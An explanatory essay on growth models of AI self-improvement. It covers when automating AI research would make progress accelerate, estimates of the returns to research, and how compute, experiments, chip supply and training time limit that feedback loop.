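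Suppose that A follows this second rule, starts at 2 and first doubles after 6 months. Its logarithm doubles every 6 months, so A reaches 4 after 6 months, 16 after a year, 256 after 18 months and 65,536 after two years. Ten doublings take about 21 months, less than half the time they take in the earlier example with an asymptote. Over the range that matters for takeoff, a process without an asymptote can be much faster than one with an asymptote.

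Ord describes one way A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. He admits that only a narrow set of functions produces this kind of growth, and that a real process could easily fall outside that set if researchers duplicate effort or ideas become harder to find. The equation alone therefore gives little reason to expect such growth in practice.

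The integral test does have the practical advantage that switching between a measure and its logarithm can't create or remove an asymptote, because if one grows without limit by some date, so does the other. By contrast, whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs, for instance, improve roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The integral test therefore partly gets around the lack of a natural scale for AI capability, but it doesn't help with a measure that can become infinite while other abilities stand still. Ord argues that METR's time horizon could do this if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests.

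### Generation time

The equations so far assume that AI improves continuously, with every small gain feeding back immediately. In reality, a better system must be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with its successor. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes. Ord estimates that it ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

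If each of these rounds takes a fixed time, A stays finite at every date, however quickly the gains grow, because only a limited number of rounds fit between any two dates and each adds a finite amount. Suppose the rule is f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, with time in years, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If instead each round takes a year and adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year and reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years.

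An asymptote therefore requires the rounds to get shorter, fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total still grows without limit, but if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 2 years. In the second case, A would reach an asymptote even if it gained only 1 each round. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, so even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

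He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advanced. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

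Once generation time reaches a floor, growth depends on how much each round improves A. If every round multiplies A by the same factor, growth settles into a very fast exponential. Ord finds this plausible. He sketches a takeoff in which growth accelerates while AI replaces slow human steps, continues exponentially at machine speed, and levels off as improvements run out. If the gains per round keep increasing, growth can stay faster than exponential, as Li and colleagues show by adding a fixed delay to the standard model. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r over each delay period. With r at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the total number of doublings would rise by about 20% every half-year.

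Takeoff could still be fast without an asymptote. Growth would not become infinite by a certain date, but a takeoff needs only a finite amount of growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The integral test depends on f at every level of A, including levels that no system has reached, so no measurement over a limited range can prove or exclude an asymptote. Monthly growth that kept rising from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on would never produce an asymptote, although the first few months would look like the start of one. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then stop because the strengths of the loops change. A finding that r is above 1 today is evidence that software progress could accelerate from here, but gives little evidence of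 how long the acceleration would last.

Even if we knew the equation exactly, the timing would be uncertain. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, at a rate that rises with A. The condition for an asymptote stays the same, but the asymptote could fall on a range of dates. The uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time, so forecasts would never become more precise relative to the time remaining.

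### Feedback between industries and laboratories

The simple model has one kind of research and a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a model in which several kinds of research support one another. For example, better software can help people design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software research does not have to pass the threshold by itself.

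In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The singularity is an asymptote in a growth model, so Ord's argument about generation time applies to it, and chip factories have particularly long generation times. The more useful result is that an r below 1 for software doesn't settle whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate. The economic loop depends on somebody spending the extra income on research, though.

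Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the threshold as an epidemiologist might. He considers a small improvement in AI's research ability and asks whether its effects grow or shrink over successive rounds of development. The answer depends on a reproduction number:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If all three are constant and capability is measured by the logarithm of A, then χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals the returns ratio r.

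Burtsev's version makes it easier to see how R could change. As developers exhaust the ideas within one approach to AI, σ rises and R eventually falls below 1. A new approach can open up more ideas and push R above 1 again. In one of his simulations, R exceeds 1 for a while but falls back below it well before AI reaches the level he uses for human-level ability. Progress from that level to the one he uses for superintelligence still takes 12 years, rather than 72 with no feedback. It takes 53 years when feedback is too weak ever to bring R to 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so these times are not forecasts, but they confirm that crossing the threshold of R = 1 is not the same as having a fast takeoff.

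Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units from every 1. In another of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share a lot of their progress take 2.8 years to get from human level to superintelligence. When three laboratories share less, the first to get there takes 6.1 years, even though these laboratories put in more research effort and have shorter development cycles. How much laboratories publish and share can therefore affect the feedback itself.

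### What nature supplies and what people supply

In the standard model, λ and β are facts about research. A company can't choose how quickly ideas become harder to find. Compute, however, depends on decisions to buy chips and use them for AI research instead of for paying customers.

C appears only in the multiplier C^λ, so it changes the speed of growth without changing p. With λ at 0.6, doubling the compute makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at any given level of A. Ten doublings of A then take about 30 months instead of 45 when β is 0.5, and 66 instead of 100 when β is 0.75. Growth still accelerates in the first case and slows down in the second. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion about compute, spending and human effort in his basic model, though he notes that more compute could also strengthen the feedback or shorten the development cycle.

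This division is less clear in practice. Burtsev's χ is part of λ in the standard model, and it depends partly on how a company works. If people must review every AI-written change and can't keep up, fewer improvements reach the next system, but χ can stay high with people closely involved if they review changes efficiently. Generation time is also mixed, because it includes the time training physically requires and the time a company chooses to spend on testing.

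C can also change as A grows. Assigning a fixed share of AI labour to other work only lowers the multiplier, but Li and colleagues show that diverting effort at a rate that rises as a power of capability changes the threshold for runaway growth. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, if a developer cuts the share of its AI labour that goes into research by about a third each time A rises tenfold, research labour still grows, but p falls from 1.1 to 1 and the growth rate stops rising.

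## How strong the measured returns to research are

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio r before AI takes over AI research, because people have been improving software for decades and there are records of how many people worked on it. So far the estimates fall on both sides of 1. If they were clearly above or clearly below 1, they would do much to settle whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate.

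### Dividing one growth rate by another

The ratio r counts doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input. If both have grown at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Suppose efficiency doubles every 6 months and research input every 9. Over 18 months, efficiency doubles three times and input twice, so r is 1.5. The method assumes extra AI effort would produce improvements at the same rate as extra human effort. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly adopt this assumption because it lets them predict the results of AI research from the history of human research.

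Much of the debate draws on estimates that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their simplest calculation covers algorithms of every kind. They took the rate of improvement from an earlier survey, which found that the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on very large problems. For research input, they used American figures from 1970 to 2014. Over that period, programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, and master's degrees about 20-fold. Each of these is roughly 7% growth a year, so r is 28 ÷ 7 = 4.

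They advise particular caution about this result. A count of graduates is a poor measure of how many people were designing algorithms. The median is also a fragile choice because nearly half the classes of algorithms in the survey had barely improved. A value slightly below the median would have put r near zero.

Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision is closer to the subject. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured research input by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, and arrived at an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch later updated this figure and added one for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The main estimates from Epoch's researchers are:

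| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | — |
| Computer vision (updated) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | — |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | — |

Chess has the best data on progress, because ratings record how strong the programs were at each date, while the estimates for AI fields rely on a single average growth rate. Chess is also the only field with a central estimate below 1, but the chess programs in the study did not use deep learning, the method behind current AI. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1, though it depends heavily on using published papers to measure research input.

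Nearly all these AI estimates concern the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson point out that the two kinds of efficiency improved at almost the same pace in image recognition, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

### Adjusting the estimates for the future

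Eth and Davidson think the historical figures leave out a lot of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. That could double r. New abilities that efficiency figures don't measure could double it again. Their best guess, which accounts for both, is that r is between 1 and 4.

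They then reduce this to 0.5 to 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without new chips. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of such an explosion if people do not prevent it. Forethought also judged the chance to be roughly even in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

These adjustments are judgements, and each changes an estimate by about a factor of two. That is enough to move every estimate in the table except the highest across the threshold of 1.

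The final range also covers very different outcomes. Suppose researchers never duplicate effort, so λ is 1, and the first doubling of software takes a month. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software improves about thirteenfold in the first year. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and the level of software in the equation goes to infinity in under four months.

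Chan and colleagues calculated that if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates for three fields and used a first doubling of 4.5 months. But their average for λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the separate exponents can't be estimated well from the data, although they hope the ratio is more reliable. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

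### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI drops the assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. His model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks).

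Progress can't keep accelerating unless AI both learns to do more tasks and gets cheaper to run. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and research needs every task in a fixed proportion. People can then concentrate on the remaining tenth, which makes research at most ten times as productive, however cheap the AI becomes. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, a company has to spread the same chips over more work, and its automated workforce does not grow. Tadepalli calculates a returns ratio for each kind of improvement, and in his model both ratios have to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

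For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four published growth rates and gets about 2.5-fold a year. He gives half the weight to the rate at which openly available models have come to need less compute to run at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. He measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

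Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the working hours still left to people. He credits 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

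That central figure is probably too high. The estimate of how much work each doubling automates comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Using all the tasks longer than an hour would put the capability returns at about 1.4. Most of METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI may be able to do an hour of coding long before it can do an hour of research that calls for good judgement.

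To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges that the published evidence allows. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the sets. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence and did not weigh how likely each value is. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the sets, which is the more robust result.

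The interval from 0.45 to 2.52 is compatible both with progress that steadily slows and with progress that keeps accelerating. The central value of 1.07 only slightly favours acceleration. The ratio would be 1 if research input had grown at 0.92 a year instead of 0.86, and published rates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The interval covers only the uncertainty in Tadepalli's inputs. His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so the real uncertainty is wider.

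In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Whether headcount measures research

Critics of these estimates object that a count of people or papers is a poor measure of research. Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters by estimating r for language models in two ways. Counting papers on language processing gives 1.9. For the second estimate, they combined OpenAI's staff, growing at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, with its spending on compute, growing at 1.3. Compute made up about two-thirds of the research budget, so total input grew at

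(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) = 1.15

Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold. The other measure of input puts r at nearly twice the threshold.

Neither measure is complete. A count of language papers leaves out computer vision research, the main source of the residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers) that modern language models use. OpenAI's payroll leaves out the academic research that its staff read. Ho and Whitfill reply that the omission may make r look too low. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would reduce the growth of input and raise r. But they add that academic ideas may contribute less, because nobody knows whether they will work in the largest models.

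A rough count can still be useful, because the calculation depends only on the growth rate of research, not its total amount. A count that misses half the researchers every year gives the same r. Chan and colleagues note that leaving out a neighbouring field distorts the result only if its workforce grew at a different rate.

Efficiency growth is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold, for all software improvements together. Converting these to continuous rates and dividing by OpenAI's input growth of 1.15 gives an r between about 0.35 and 2. To narrow this range, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the compute used to train models since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. There is no public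 data on the last of these.

### Past gains and growing compute

The historical estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the extra compute. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get bigger made up a factor of about 2,700, while the gain that did not depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold.

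The larger gains can still be real, since companies do train at large scale. But each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy improvements to find, and these would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson accept this possibility but reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments each year on the same machines.

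Researchers disagree about how large the correction should be. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute contributes two-thirds of research input, and labour can partly make up for a shortage of it, holding compute fixed divides r by three. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. The right correction depends on how much progress researchers can make without running more experiments.

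### Approaching physical limits

Returns must eventually fall because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and some limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses 50% of a chip's potential speed, further work can at most double the program's speed. Tadepalli adds that researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

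Eth and Davidson answer that nothing suggests the overall limit lies just above human ability. They compare AI training with human learning. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years. When they wrote, the largest AI training runs used nearly 10^26, about a hundred times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person, training could take at least a hundred times less computation, which is nearly seven doublings of efficiency. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rough, and a brain's way of learning may not suit computer chips. The comparison gives some reason to think there is plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall as efficiency improves.

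### What an experiment could settle

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing records will add little, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software.
- Test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones.
- Vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of what looks like better software is really better data.

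A trial might randomly assign compute budgets to twenty similar teams, each with the same model and three months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Some teams would get ten times as much compute for experiments as others. If the teams with more compute found only slightly larger improvements, ideas and labour would be the main limit, and the historical estimates would need little correction. If their improvements were several times larger, a correction as severe as Ho and Whitfill's would look justified. The organisers would then have to retest the best methods in a very large training run, since methods that help a small model may not help a large one. Few organisations can afford such a run, which is one reason Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would fully settle the question.

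*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic. It argues that for the next year or two, AI systems will probably be unable to do some parts of AI research, so experiments with them would show diminishing returns even if a later system that could do everything would not. This is a good objection to measuring r by setting today's AI agents to work and watching whether they speed up. It is a weaker objection to the trial of random budgets, which could use human researchers and would still show how much progress depends on compute.

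### Whether r is a constant of nature

Estimates of r range from 0.8 to 4 across fields, and for language models they also depend on which people are counted, so r is not a physical constant. Each estimate summarises how a particular community of researchers performed over a particular period. That performance depended partly on how hard the problems were, which nobody chose, and partly on what people decided to work on.

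Developers can use a better training method to make a model cheaper or to make the next one more capable. Eth and Davidson observe that developers tend to be much more excited by the second. This preference affects r only if the share of researchers working on efficiency changes, because with a constant share their number grows as fast as the total. If total staff grow 2.4-fold a year while the share working on efficiency falls by a fifth each year, the number working on efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year. With Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth, r is then about 1.4 when calculated from the number working on efficiency, compared with about 1.05 when calculated from total staff.

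The returns also depend on whether laboratories publish their results, which lets each benefit from research that others paid for. If they keep results secret, several may spend months making the same discovery, which lowers λ and with it r. Most of the historical estimates come from a period when AI researchers published much of their work, so they may overstate the returns in a more secretive industry. AI systems working inside a single company might avoid some of this duplication by sharing everything they learn.

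People could also try to influence the ratio. Eth and Davidson note that r would normally have to be exactly 1 for progress to stay exponential, which would be a strange coincidence. But governments might hold it near 1 by tightening restrictions when progress sped up and relaxing them when it slowed, as many did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out a software intelligence explosion in his model, however fast capability improved. A regulator would have to measure efficiency growth to within a few per cent to know whether a cap on efficiency had achieved this.

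## Whether chips and experiments hold the loop back

AI systems doing research could work around the clock, but they would still need chips to test their ideas. Testing a new way to train a language model usually requires training one that way and comparing it with a model trained the old way. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips, untested ideas would pile up much faster than results. Experiments already use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

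AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock has to take chips from other uses to run more of them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Further growth on a similar scale would take a lot of compute away from experiments.

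### The elasticity of substitution

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If a company minimizing the cost of a fixed amount of research responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 0.5% more, because compute is a poor replacement for people, the elasticity is 0.5.

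The standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity (unrelated to Burtsev's σ), L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. L and K are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so effort starts at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

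If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, an elasticity of 1 means effort rises to √10, or about 3.2, times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times. At this lower elasticity, adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, so effort can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times its old level.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
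|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. At an elasticity of 0.83, it is 32 times today's effort. With λ (the exponent for duplicated effort) at 0.6, software progress could become eight times as fast before the shortage of compute stopped it from speeding up further. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Raising that weight from a half to two-thirds, with the elasticity still at 0.83, would lower the ceiling from 32 to about 8 times today's effort.

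The formula is hard to trust over such large changes. Someone fitting it in the 1950s, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, would have concluded that unlimited computing power could at most double the pace of AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the elasticity changes the condition for runaway growth when the stock of chips is fixed:

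- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that the returns ratio r exceeds 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divides r by three, is this case with a weight of one-third on labour.
- If it is below 1, runaway growth can't happen unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

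### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. For each, they gathered staff numbers, average pay, the cost of renting chips and the compute used in training. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so the size of the companies' response should show how readily they replace one with the other.

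Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour at 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore changed one assumption, replacing the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

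The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether we measure compute or frontier-size experiments. As a simplified example, suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a quarter, and companies respond by using 16 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is then 2. But suppose the largest models also need 16 times as much compute as before. Each frontier-size experiment then costs four times as much, but the number per researcher hasn't changed, so the elasticity between experiments and researchers is zero.

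Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI split its spending between research and training compute, a ratio of 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices in a different way. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

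A cheaper test than giving teams random budgets, suggested in that paper, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from the two together, the elasticity would probably be low. Their guesses would be weak evidence, but at least these managers decide every week which experiments get chips.

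### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought replies to the compute objection that better algorithms let experiments use less computing time. This is true if experiments only have to reach a fixed size, but not if they must keep up with the largest models. The company will use the same algorithms to train a more capable model on its chips, so a test at one-tenth of the frontier will take as much computing time as before. On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

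Researchers already learn a lot from small models, for example by using scaling laws to predict a large model's performance. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand tests instead of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, such a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for runaway growth. It raises the limit a thousandfold, but AI labour eventually reaches the new limit too. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

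Small tests can also mislead. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, describes research there that found the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that ran only small tests could easily have undervalued it.

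Changes that work separately may also fail when combined. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work in one model. He expects more agents and compute to bring more repetition and waste, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential. His argument rests more on experience of building models than on measurement, but low-compute tests of one change at a time would miss interactions between changes.

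Better researchers could waste less compute by finding programming errors before a long run begins, stopping failing runs early and choosing more promising ideas. In some settings, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose one experiment in twenty now produces a useful improvement. If better judgement raised that to one in ten, the same chips would yield twice as many improvements. Even perfect judgement would yield only twenty times the current number, so this gain, too, is large but limited, unless each improvement also became larger.

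Experiments on some abilities need more than chips. A computer can check a proof or a program in seconds, but progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive feedback from the physical world. The loop could therefore run quickly in AI research and mathematics while other abilities lag behind.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The stock of chips is fixed in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the real stock is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, goes on sale.

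Capacity to run AI agents has grown by 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power has grown by 2.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, as well as on how many calculations they can do. Even without better software, the potential supply of AI labour is therefore growing faster than the computing power available for experiments, so the elasticity matters more.

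If the elasticity is below 1, research effort will eventually grow only as fast as compute, however plentiful AI labour becomes. Software efficiency would then double r times for every doubling of compute. If compute for experiments doubled every nine months, software efficiency would double every seven and a half months with r at 1.2, and about every eleven months with r at 0.8. Progress would still be quick by the standards of most industries, but the supply of chips would limit how fast it went. Progress would be slower if experiments had to grow with the largest models.

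Chip production depends on components that few companies can make. An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. Advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of very short connections. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the tightest constraint on AI chip production moves from one component to another. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became scarce, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Logic is likely to become a more serious constraint after that. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's packaging and memory supply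 in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Logic had been easier to obtain because phones and personal computers use the same factories, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding phone makers, whereas more memory required new production lines.

Data centres need electricity as well as chips. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company with enough chips may still have to wait for a grid connection or for permission to build. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

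### AI that improves chips

AI could also help relieve the shortage of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, and helps produce more chips. AI systems already assist with chip design. If they could also control robots well enough to build and run factories, the production loop would no longer depend on the supply of human workers.

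These hardware loops are slower than the software loop because a better chip design still has to be manufactured. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Those times apply to existing factories. A new factory takes years, which is why Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed in his model of a software intelligence explosion.

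Better AI can also bring in the money to buy more chips, because a company whose models improve can earn more or attract more investment. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A single company can grow this fast by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but all companies together can't. When memory is sold out, extra spending mostly raises memory prices until new production lines open.

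### How long a training run takes

Training also takes time, and a new model can't do much to help design its successor until most of its own training is done. If a full run takes three months, at most four can be done one after another in a year. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected them to stop growing around 2027, at about nine months.

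That limit comes from a calculation about when to start. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and a run is stuck with the chips and methods it began with. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g a year, a run of length T gets an amount of effective computation proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* uses the rule that the best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and hardware improving 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4, so the best length is about 8.6 months.

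The same rule implies that the best run length gets shorter as progress speeds up. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, g would rise to about 11.3 and the best length would fall to about one month. Today's training times reflect how long it is currently worth waiting, so they don't set a fixed minimum for generation time. But on the same chips, a one-month run does only about an eighth of the computation of an 8.6-month run, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference before the shorter run produced an equally good model.

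Physical limits set a minimum time for training a network. Training adjusts the network in a long series of steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips can speed up each step or let it use more data, but they can't run successive steps at the same time. Improving an existing model avoids some of this delay, but a new design requires training from scratch.

### Which limits come from decisions

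Nobody can choose how long it takes to make a chip, but the number of factories today depends on what managers decided several years ago. During the 2026 memory shortage, for example, existing production lines could make only a limited amount, however urgently buyers wanted more. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new lines at SK Hynix and the machines inside them. If they had made such offers three years earlier, and SK Hynix had accepted, the shortage would probably have been milder.

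Investors influence how long the growth can continue. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep expanding at the same rate, they would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI laboratories' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. If investors lost confidence, the supply of chips could slow well before any factory reached a technical limit. If they became more enthusiastic, it would still take years to build new factories.

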